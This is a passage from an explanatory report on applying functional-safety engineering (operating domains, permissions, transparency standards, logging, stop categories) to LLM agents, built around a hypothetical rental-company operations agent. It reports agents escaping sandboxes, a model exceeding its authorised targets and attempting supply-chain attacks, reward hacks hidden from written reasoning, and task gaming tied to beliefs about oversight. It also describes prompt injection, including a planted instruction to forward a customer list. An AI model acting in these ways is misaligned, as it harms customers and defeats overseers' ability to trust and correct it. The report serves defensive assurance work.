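Criticism of the ODD also comes from within the field. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) argues that a human description of the domain does not match what a learned component responds to. McDermid is also the lead author of *The Safety of Autonomy*, whose method begins by defining the operating context.

Ryan and McDermid start with cases where the description works. An engineer builds a motor for a certain temperature range, and a simple sensor shows when the temperature leaves it. A human operator understands the surroundings much as the designers did, and can react when something is wrong. But a learned image classifier works on arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it fails need not correspond to "fog", "junction" or any other human category. Ryan and McDermid show a photograph of street art on a building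 that a widely used program labelled as a bus. They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost the information about where she was heading.

If Ryan and McDermid are right, a more detailed ODD may make things worse by giving engineers false confidence. Their approach still starts with the human version of the ODD, which engineers would use to design the component. Engineers would then probe the trained component to find out where it works, and use the gaps between that and the human version to design safeguards and better detectors. They would retrain the component only when a gap is dangerous and no other measure would handle it better, partly because retraining can change where the component works again.

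This is a short position paper, and one photograph and one crash can't show how large the mismatch usually is. It also acknowledges that the feasibility of its proposal is unknown. But the difficulty should be greater for a language model, which accepts any text, than for a classifier that only has to recognise what is on a road.

### Surroundings made of text

The operations agent's environment consists of emails, database records, files, websites and messages from other companies' agents. Anyone who knows the rental company's email address can add to it, from anywhere and at almost no cost. The web gives outsiders many more ways to do so. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script could carry malicious instructions.

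The palletising robot's program reaches it separately from the cartons, so nothing printed on a carton can reprogram the arm. The operations agent, however, receives its instructions and incoming mail in the same context, so text in an email can act as an instruction. Developers train models to give instructions and mail different weight, but the model still processes both as one sequence of tokens.

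Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which OpenAI describes as embedding malicious instructions in content that an agent processes, so that the agent follows the attacker's intent instead of the user's. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, calls the injection *indirect* when the instructions are in something the agent retrieves, such as a document, web page or tool result. The email about Halvorsen's move could contain a line telling the agent to forward the customer list to a stranger. If the harness saves that line as a note, the agent can read it again on later jobs, even after someone has deleted the email. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, with targets ranging from a browser extension to an agent's memory.

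No instrument can detect when a software agent has left its intended environment. A vehicle can measure rain, but a mail server handles an email with a planted instruction like any other email. Training a second model to flag suspicious text helps, but that model is also a learned component, with the mismatch that Ryan and McDermid describe. An agent that has deviated from its task may also keep running normally and then report that the job is done.

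ISO 21448's argument about rare surprises fails here because attackers deliberately search for unknown unsafe scenarios. Once they find one that works, they can use it against every company whose agent runs on the same model. An attacker may send a sentence tomorrow that would appear by accident only once in a billion emails. The car industry can cover hazards in one standard and attacks in another, but hostile text is part of the normal environment for an agent that reads email from strangers.

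### How often planted text diverts an agent

Developers made planted instructions much less effective during 2026, although the results depend heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no successful attacks in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. For Opus 4.8, released in May, VentureBeat reported a rate of 31 percent for a browser agent before safeguards.

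In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5.

OpenAI's results show that an attack's route affects how often it succeeds. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low model failure rate on attacks typed directly into a chat and a higher one on attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. The gap remained in October, when *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gave GPT-6 Sol's robustness as 99.99 percent against direct attacks and 97.13 percent against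 indirect ones.

Even an agent that scores 97.13 percent is vulnerable to repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2.87 percent chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 different emails would have about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. The chance is lower when attempts resemble one another, as real ones do, and higher when the attacker learns from failures. The increase in the Opus 4.6 results from the first attempt to the 200th also shows why an agent shouldn't be judged by a single try.

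Products on the market may do much worse against attacks than the best models do in their developers' tests. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes a review of 100 commercial agents in which only 11 percent withstood a single hostile document. Agents that write code or operate computers were the most exposed. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, during long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Buyers have trouble comparing products because developers publish such different figures. In May, VentureBeat found attack results for four settings from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and none from Google.

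A developer could try to shrink the unknown area as carmakers do, by collecting attacks and training on them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more collected attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times, so its size doesn't reliably show how many kinds of attack remain undiscovered.

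### Khlaaf's ODD for AI systems

The most developed proposal for applying the ODD to AI, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), predates most language model agents. Khlaaf criticizes most AI audits for examining a system's general properties without considering where it will operate. For general-purpose models, Khlaaf argues that the lack of a defined operating envelope has made risk assessment intractable, because there are too many applications and therefore too many risks.

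Khlaaf considers it contrary to established safety practice to assume that evaluators must first work out how to assess a general model for every conceivable task. In aviation, for comparison, type certification approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. There is no standard procedure for approving "generic" vehicles for every domain. A model with many uses would likewise need a separate risk assessment for each.

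Khlaaf's ODD has five categories:

- **application or domain**, such as health, finance or law
- **users and agents**, meaning the people involved, including those whose data the system uses and anyone assigned to check its output
- **vector**, the part of the system through which harm can enter or spread, such as training data, the model or an interface
- **protected characteristics**, such as age, race and disability
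- **assets**, such as data, money and computing equipment

The analyst goes through all five for every hazard, even where no risk seems likely. One of Khlaaf's worked examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represents some groups. The domain is health, the person affected is the end user, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The possible effect is that the classifier misses cancers on darker skin.

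The charge of intractability is convincing, since the guideword analysis of the operations agent worked only for a narrow job. The comparison with aircraft gives weaker support for the remedy. An aircraft's type certificate covers routes the assessors never examined, because the loads on a wing depend on speed, weight and weather, and engineers can test the extremes of each. Nobody has a similarly short list of quantities that determine how a model will respond to a text, so we shouldn't expect even a well-written ODD to do as much for an agent as it does for a vehicle.

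Khlaaf's categories also serve a different purpose from SAE's conditions. An analyst can use them to decide where to look and who might be hurt, but an entry such as "health" has no measured limit, so there is no way to detect when the system goes beyond it. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard, arguing that the design of a learned model determines how it learns and not what it learns. The proposal usefully treats security threats as one kind of hazard, so the same analysis can cover a planted instruction and a mix-up between two customers named Halvorsen.

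### An ODD for the operations agent

Whoever writes an ODD for the agent has to decide how much detail to include. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, warn that completely describing an open environment could be intractable. They recommend starting with a rough description and adding detail only where the safety analysis needs it. A delivery robot's ODD, for example, needs to cover slippery floors and wet camera lenses, but it may not need to distinguish rain from a spilled drink.

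Suppose the rental company follows this advice and restricts the agent to changing customers' addresses. A first version of the ODD might look like this.

| Line of the ODD | Can software enforce it? | How, or what prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests come only from employees, during office hours | Yes | The harness requires a company login and checks the time |
| The agent opens no websites | Yes | The network blocks them |
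| Emails are under 500 words and have no attachments | Yes | The mail server checks before passing them on |
| Emails come from customers | Partly | The server can check the sending account, but a thief may be using it |
| The request is about a change of address | Partly | A classifier can sort requests, with some errors |
| The email identifies exactly one customer | Partly | A search finds two Halvorsens, but can't tell that a customer gave the wrong account number |
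| The customer has really moved | No | The fact lies outside the company's systems |
| The email contains nothing intended to redirect the agent | No | A planted instruction is text like any other |
| The agent changes one address per job | Yes | The harness allows one change, to the address fields only |
| The confirmation goes to the email address already on file | Yes | The harness fills in the recipient |

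Software can enforce the lines about timing, format and the agent's own actions. It has trouble with lines about what a text means, and it can't enforce those about whether a text is true or what its writer intended. Safety depends most on those lines. The port truck's safety, by contrast, depends on rain, speed and lane markings, which can be measured.

Under ISO's rule about broad entries, a company that writes "emails from customers" declares that its agent can handle every email a customer's account could send, including hostile ones. The company could narrow the entry by replacing email with a web form that accepts only a street, a town and a postcode. The form would leave little room for planted instructions, but the company would then hardly need a language model, since an ordinary program can copy three fields into a database.

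Physical machines present a similar trade-off. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, which extends the definition of an ODD to any AI system, notes that full automation already works in tightly restricted surroundings, as with driverless metro trains and robots in cages. In very open surroundings, engineers usually have to accept less automation or very slow machines. An agent that handles email from anyone with no human check is fully automated in surroundings as open as a public road.

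### Limiting what the agent may do

The table's last two lines concern the agent's actions, not its surroundings. Osborne and Hawkins make the same distinction between the domain in which a system operates and its capabilities. A car's most dangerous capability is moving at speed, which can't be removed because it is also the car's purpose. Software permissions can be much more selective, so a company may be able to restrict the agent's actions and leave its surroundings mostly undescribed.

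This works well against the planted line about the customer list. If the harness fills in the recipient of every email, the list can't go to the stranger, whatever the model outputs. Engineers don't have to foresee the wording of the attack. Permissions also limit the damage when the agent makes an ordinary mistake. With unrestricted access to the database, one bad job could overwrite the addresses of all 4,000 customers. If each job can change only one address and the agent runs 30 jobs a day, it can get at most 30 addresses wrong in a day.

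Some researchers build such limits into whole groups of agents. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* describes a safeguard by Peters-Gill and colleagues for agents that pass work to one another. On one benchmark, no attack succeeded. On another, the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with safeguards applied to each agent separately, which is a small loss if the result holds outside the benchmark.

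Permissions don't help when a permitted action is harmful only in certain circumstances. A thief who has taken over Halvorsen's email account can report a move and receive the company's next photocopier. Every tool call was allowed, and the harm depends on whether Halvorsen has really moved. To prevent it, somebody has to think about the world outside the database and, for example, require a phone call to the customer's old number. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can both read customer records and send messages to new addresses can leak the records, although each action is routine. And for an agent with a command line, the list of permitted actions is nearly as open-ended as the environment it was supposed to replace.

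A limit also has to be a real barrier, and an instruction to the model is not one. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But independent evaluators saw Astra attempt simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude models tried to leave their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, in up to 32 percent of Anthropic's test scenarios, and that explicit guardrails cut the attempts by 68 to 96 percent.

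Real barriers can fail too. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that agents had got out of test environments. A software agent can search for weak points from inside its environment, which the palletising robot's fence never had to withstand.

How far permissions can replace a description of the environment therefore depends on the worst outcome they still allow. In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison commented on 6,000 injection attempts that had all failed. He still advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through (Willison, 2026). By that standard, the rental company can let its agent change addresses, because an employee can change them back. Sending a photocopier to the new address is harder to undo, so the first delivery there should wait until someone has spoken to the customer.

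## Can anyone inspect why an agent acted as it did?

If the rental company's agent picks the wrong Halvorsen and a photocopier goes to a stranger, the company has to find out why, partly to judge whether the agent will do it again. When the palletising robot drops a carton, an engineer can find the lines in its program that released the gripper. Nobody can do that with the agent's model, but an employee can ask the agent why it chose that record and get a clear, plausible answer within seconds. The committee behind one of the robotics-era standards considered such answers beyond the state of the art, and didn't foresee that agents would easily produce explanations that are hard to trust.

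### What assessors inspect in ordinary software

Assessors of safety software read the program as well as test it. Suppose one requirement for the palletising cell is that the arm stay still while the conveyor signals a jam. The integrator numbers the requirement and records which lines of the program implement it and which test exercises those lines. An assessor can then trace requirements to code to find missing functions, and trace code back to requirements to find functions that nobody asked for.

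In a code review, an engineer who didn't write the code reads it and looks for cases the author forgot, such as a jam signal that arrives while the arm is swinging. In static analysis, a program does a similar check without running the code. Some of these programs can prove that no sequence of inputs will make the arm move during a jam, which no amount of testing could establish.

All of this relies on someone being able to work back through a program's code to find out how and why it made a decision. This is possible with ordinary software because engineers put their intentions into it through a logical process, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report's text unchanged. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution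 of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, adds that safety arguments have traditionally depended on proving that a system behaves deterministically.

The operations agent's harness can pass this kind of inspection, but the model can't. An assessor can read the lines of the harness that allow one address change per job and check that no output from the model gets past them. If the company requires the agent to ask the employee whenever a search finds two matching customers, an assessor can trace that requirement to a sentence in the standing instructions, but no further, because no identifiable piece of code turns the sentence into behaviour. The model's billions of parameters do that together, and TR 5469 acknowledges that the parameters of complex networks are often too complicated for anyone to understand or verify.

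### How the standards treat software that nobody can read

IEC 61508 discourages AI but gives little help to anyone who has to assess it. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to the most demanding, SIL 4, and rates software techniques for each level. According to the chip maker Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition recommends against AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Another part of that edition, though, suggests that AI could efficiently support supervisory actions in a system with several different channels. Neither passage describes how to examine an AI component. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by two researchers at a German occupational safety institute, concludes that the standard contains no usable information on the subject.

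ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024 to fill the gap. It is guidance and sets no requirements. It defines three technology classes, from software that existing methods can handle (Class I) to software for which no sufficient methods are known (Class III). The draft third edition of IEC 61508 now uses the same classes. One product can contain several classes. The code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

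TR 5469 combines the class with a usage level. At level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system. Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing such a system, and level C covers AI that affects a safety function indirectly, for instance by changing how often that function has to act. At level D, the AI can't affect any safety function, because a barrier such as a sandbox separates them. TR 5469 offers no adequate methods for Class III software at levels A to C. Engineers can apply the existing standards to any class at level D.

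This is useful for agents because it lets a company use a model nobody can inspect, as long as no protection depends on that model. For example, if the harness fills in the recipient of every email, the model plays no part in keeping the customer list from strangers. The model becomes part of the safety function, at the level where TR 5469 gives no help, once the company relies on an instruction never to forward the list. Many companies probably start relying on the model this way without noticing, since writing an instruction is much quicker than changing the harness.

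The German researchers object in KAN's article, written when TR 5469 was still a draft, that its classes depend only on whether a technology complies with present or future standards and ignore the technology's own features. The objection is fair, because an engineer who sees a language model placed in Class III learns that nobody knows how to assess it, but not what makes it hard to assess or what might help.

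Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects that the classification in TR 5469 treats AI as an oracle that ordinary software consults before deciding what to do. That description doesn't fit adaptive control. In NASA flight experiments with an MD-11 airliner, a neural network converted the pilots' usual control inputs into engine thrust commands, so its output steered the aircraft. Ladkin's paper doesn't deal with language models, but an agent resembles the airliner's controller more than the oracle, since the harness turns the model's output directly into actions.

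IEEE 7007, the standard for robot ethics, shows most clearly what a standard can do when its logic is explicit. It contains ontologies, which are sets of concepts with precise relations between them, written as axioms in a formal logic notation called Common Logic Interchange Format. An axiom in this style might state that every action that breaks a norm has an agent responsible for it. If a robot's designers describe its plans in the same vocabulary, a program can derive which norms a plan breaks, and a person can check every step of the derivation.

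The operations agent's model has no variable called "norm" or "responsible" for an axiom to refer to. Somebody would have to translate each of its actions into the standard's vocabulary and decide, for example, whether a confirmation sent to the other Halvorsen counts as a disclosure of personal data. The derivation would then be sound, but it would explain the translator's description rather than the model's output. Engineers, lawyers and ethicists can still use IEEE 7007 as a shared dictionary, which is one of the uses IEEE intends. IEEE's planned extension should transfer more easily because it classifies risks and their sources, which doesn't require seeing inside a model.

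### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of IEEE 7001, which covers software such as chatbots as well as robots. The draft organizes transparency around five groups of people rather than around code: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other expert advisers. Each group has its own scale from level 0, no transparency, to level 5, the most that is achievable. The scales are independent, so a system can score well for one group and badly for another.

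The committee defined each level as a property that is either demonstrably present or not, so that transparency could be tested. The table lists the levels for two of the groups, using Winfield and colleagues' abbreviated version for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
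| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in an existing open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

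The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets the three below it. A designer may meet the users' levels separately, for example by offering the simulation without the manual. The committee deliberately set the higher levels beyond existing practice, and in 2021 the two question-answering functions were still research topics in robotics.

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the method on RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and a chatbot that runs over the internet. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that RoboTED kept no record of events, which would make accidents nearly impossible to investigate. Winfield and colleagues therefore assume that the maker has added a recorder. The next table shows their result beside a grading of the operations agent on the same scales.

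| Group | RoboTED | Operations agent | What the agent's level depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4, going by the wording | It produces fluent answers to both questions, but a manual can cover its behaviour only if the job is narrow |
| Public | 1 | 1 | Its emails have to state that an automated system wrote them |
| Certifiers | 2 | 2, for a narrow job | The company can describe the system and its tests, but the AI developer holds the details of the training data |
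| Investigators | 2 | 2, or 3 with a standard log format | Level 4 requires the reasons for decisions |
| Expert advisers | 2 | 2 | The company has to carry out an ethical risk assessment |

The rows for the public and the expert advisers transfer easily because they don't depend on how the system reaches its decisions. In the users' row, oddly, the agent does best on the levels that were hardest for robots and may fail the easiest one, the manual. RoboTED's maker could get the same result by replacing the old chatbot with a language model. The bear would appear to gain two levels, but nobody would know any more about why it crawled towards the stairs.

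For a robot with explicit rules, a designer can build a "why" function that looks up the rule that triggered a movement and puts it into words. When an employee asks the operations agent why it changed the second Halvorsen's record, the harness instead adds the question to the context and runs the model again. The model then produces a likely continuation, such as "because the telephone number matched the one in the email". The match may be the real cause. But the model may also tend to pick whichever record comes last in a list, with the match serving only as an explanation afterwards, and the employee can't tell from the answer which of these happened.

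IEEE's definition of transparency should exclude the second case, because it requires information that is honest and "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior". But the test for level 3 is whether the function is present, and a sensible reply to an assessor's typed question is evidence that it is. The definition therefore suits language model agents better than the test does. An assessor could fix the test by requiring evidence that explanations match causes, for example by reversing the order of the two records and checking whether the agent still chooses by telephone number.

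Level 4 fares better because a company can check an agent's predictions about its own behavior. If the agent says it would ask the employee whenever two customers share a name, the company can set up 50 such cases and count how often it asks.

A bad explanation can be more harmful than no explanation. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model, and TR 5469 warns that a system's explanation of its decisions may be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. Winfield and colleagues also consider it misleading to call a system simply "compliant" with the standard, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. An agent that only announces that it is automated would therefore comply.

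### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models now produce written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they output an answer or a tool call. This text may be more useful to investigators than an explanation written afterwards. The model works partly from it when producing the tool call, so unlike a later explanation, it can influence the action. If the harness saves the text, the company may have a record that meets level 4 of the investigators' scale, the reasons for decisions. That depends on whether the text is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what led to the action.

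Researchers often plant a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals why it chose an answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* describes the procedure. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option it didn't pick the first time. The researchers keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer, so the hint must have made a difference, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. If it doesn't, they usually conclude that the reasoning is unfaithful.

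The evidence from 2025 is mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an experiment in which three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. But the experiment used only one set of exam questions and only hints that invite flattery or deference. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful reasoning on naturally worded questions without planted hints, too. Some models justified answers that came from systematic biases without mentioning those biases. Others used plainly illogical steps to simplify a problem. Reasoning models did better here as well, but their reasoning was still sometimes unfaithful.

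*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the hint test. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching the text for a mention can mislead because a model may mention a hint that had no influence. This is a reasonable point about what faithfulness means, although the experiments behind it used small models with at most 8 billion parameters. Even so, a planted sentence in an email could shift which facts a model considers, and the written reasoning could then follow correctly from those facts. That reasoning may be faithful in a sense, but an accident investigator reading it would still miss the planted sentence.

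*Lie to Me* also describes a more direct kind of test, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after they remove most of the reasoning, the reasoning can't have contributed much. Work of this kind suggests that a model's faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured. An assessor therefore can't apply a faithfulness score from exam questions to changes of address.

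Training can unintentionally make written reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Google disclosed that a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally been applied to a model's reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by altering a test so that a faulty program passes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

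The model kept taking shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the rest of the passage, in which signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent while shortcut-related words in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. This comparison is the best evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one small run.

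Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A company that buys access to a model can't tell whether its developer has followed such a rule, so an assessor who wants to rely on written reasoning should ask the developer for a record of whether any training put pressure on that reasoning, even by accident. A model can also pass every available test and later be found to have a relevant ability that nobody had measured. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

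Written reasoning is still useful. When the operations agent's reasoning includes "the email asks me to forward the customer list", the company has found a problem, even if the text leaves out other factors. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence, because the omitted factors may be the ones that mattered. An investigator can use the text to find leads, but should not record it in the accident report as the established cause.

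### What interpretability research can show an assessor

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, so they don't have to trust anything the model writes. They look for internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see how the output changes. Suppose the developer of the agent's model finds a pattern that is active when the model processes text as an instruction. If the pattern is active on a sentence in a customer's email, and suppressing it stops the agent from following that sentence, the developer has good evidence about one cause of one kind of failure.

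Assessors of ordinary software expect stronger evidence than interpretability experiments provide. Static analysis can establish that no input will make a robot arm move during a jam. An interpretability experiment covers only the inputs researchers tried and the patterns they identified, and other patterns may produce the same behaviour. As of late 2026, no method gives an assessor a complete account of how a large language model gets from its context to a tool call. An assessor who learns that a model contains a dangerous mechanism has good reason to withhold approval, but shouldn't approve a model just because a search found nothing.

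Access is another obstacle. The rental company sends text to the developer's model over a network and gets text back, so it can't look at the model's internal patterns. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 mentions methods that don't need this access, which randomly alter the input and observe how the output changes, but they only work for certain kinds of neural network. It also sensibly recommends evaluating how interpretable a model is and documenting the results, even where full explanation is out of reach, because the results help with choosing between models and analysing failures.

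Ladkin calls a model traceable to the extent that it can output, on request, a chain of reasoning which establishes that its answer is correct or justified. A language model may meet this definition even when its stated reasons aren't what caused its answer. For the employee who wants to know whether the agent changed the right record, comparing the telephone numbers is enough. But an assessor has to predict what the agent will do with a case nobody has tried, and for that they need to know what produced the last answer, even if it was well justified.

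Behavioural experiments can get closer to causes. *why do models task game* investigates why models satisfy the letter of a task at the expense of its purpose. Its researchers call this kind of investigation model forensics. They found that task gaming by DeepSeek v4 Pro was causally influenced by what they call the model's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points. An integrator can run such experiments without seeing inside the model if it can reproduce the situation in which the agent acted.

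### What a log must hold

A recorder captures what happened, but people have to explain why. Winfield and colleagues model their recorder on aircraft flight recorders and consider such a device essential for investigating accidents with autonomous systems. The EU's Machinery Regulation also includes a recording requirement.

This requirement suits agents better than robots. A robot's recorder captures only what its sensors detect, and they may miss the cause of an accident. The operations agent's model receives all its input as text through the harness, so the harness can save all of it. The storage is cheap. A job with ten steps and 20,000 tokens of context per step, at about four characters per token, produces a 0.8-megabyte log. Thirty such jobs a day produce less than 9 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick.

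A list of tool calls is not enough to reconstruct an action. It would show that the agent changed the wrong Halvorsen's address, but not what led to the choice. The log needs at least the following entries.

| Entry in the log | What an investigator can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| The complete context sent to the model at each step | Whether the email contained a planted instruction, or the harness had dropped an important line to save space |
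| Every stored note, with its date and origin | Whether the rule about matching telephone numbers came from an earlier job |
| The model's full output, with its written reasoning if the developer supplies it | What the model produced before the harness acted on it |
| The exact model version and the settings for picking tokens | Whether the developer had replaced the model since the last assessment |
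| The versions of the harness, standing instructions, tools and permissions | Whether a manager had told the agent not to bother staff with questions |
| Each tool call, the harness's decision to allow it and the result | Whether the database returned one Halvorsen or two |
| The affected records before and after the change | What to restore |
| The time, the person who made the request and anyone who approved a step | Who knew what, and when |

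The log has to contain the model's outputs, because running the model again may produce different ones. An investigator can then replay the job exactly as it happened without running the model.

Repeated runs can reveal drift, and they can also help explain a single accident. The investigator takes the context from the step where the agent chose the wrong record and reruns that step many times, with and without the note about telephone numbers. If the agent picks the wrong Halvorsen far more often with the note, the note was a cause of the mistake, whatever reason the agent gave when the employee asked. Nobody can run a comparable test on the warehouse's dropped carton, because the exact suction, weight and position can't be restored. An agent's log can therefore partly make up for the shortcomings of its explanations. However, the method finds only causes that the investigator thinks to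 vary, and a company that wants to use it should put continued access to old model versions in its contract.

The log also has to be stored where the agent can't alter it. An agent with a command line may be able to edit or delete files on its own computer, so the harness should send each entry to a separate system that can add records but never change them.

Privacy is a harder problem for the operations agent than for most robots. In another of their examples, Winfield and colleagues specify a hospital cleaning robot whose log contains no personal data. The operations agent's log consists largely of customers' emails and addresses, and removing them would remove the evidence of why it acted as it did. The company has to restrict who can read the log and decide how long to keep it, and customers may reasonably object if it is kept for a long time.

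IEEE 7001 doesn't settle these details. The draft describes the recorder only in very general terms, and in 2021 robots in general had no standard log format, although cars did. For agents, somebody still has to turn the general requirement into a list of entries like the one above, in a format that investigators outside the company can read.

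## Does an agent have a safe state, and can it be stopped?

A log helps the rental company understand an accident afterwards, but the company also needs a way to stop the agent while it is doing damage. A palletising arm at rest is in a safe state, but an agent that has stopped may have left a job half done, and programs it started may still be running.

### How machines stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the robot-arm manufacturer Universal Robots explains in *Stop Categories*. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to rest under control and then removes power. A category 2 stop brings the robot to rest under control and leaves the power on.

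Category 0 relies on the least equipment, but Schneider Electric, an industrial controls maker, describes it as an uncontrolled stop. A palletising arm that halts this way in mid-swing may jolt and drop its carton. Category 1 avoids the jolt as long as the motors still respond. Engineers choose between the two based on the risk assessment and what the machine has to do. Category 2 is for interruptions such as a change of operating mode. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for stopping when there is danger, presumably because a fault could set a powered arm moving again.

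An emergency stop button therefore triggers category 0 or 1. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls the button a "complementary protective measure", meaning a backup to the main safeguards. Those have to be the fence and the gate switch, because the arm can hit someone before anybody reaches the button. The European Union's Machinery Regulation has separate rules for normal, operational and emergency stops, and another for the loss of power or of a network connection, which can halt a machine unexpectedly.

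### The minimal risk condition

Cutting the power doesn't make a car safe in the middle lane of a motorway. Vehicle engineers therefore use the term *minimal risk condition*, which BSI (2022) defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision. SAE's J3016 applies the term when a trip "cannot or should not be continued" (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022). At the two highest levels of automation, the driving system has to reach this condition without relying on a human to take over.

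The right way to stop depends on where the vehicle is and what has gone wrong. In BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt on the spot. A proposal for United Nations guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for the vehicle to end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, but leaves open how it gets there. According to iTeh Standards, ISO 23793-1 also covers how a vehicle stays at a standstill and how it resumes afterwards. The industry was still settling its vocabulary in December 2025, when SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) classified the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped.

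For some machines, standing still is the wrong response. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call a system passively safe if it "remains safe if it does not perform any actions". The palletising robot mostly meets that definition, but a drone that inspects underground mines doesn't. In one of their case studies, a drone has to retrace its route and land when it loses its signal. An operations agent is passively safe when idle, but halfway through a job it may, like the drone, need to take further action to reach a safe state.

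### IEEE 7009 and its extension

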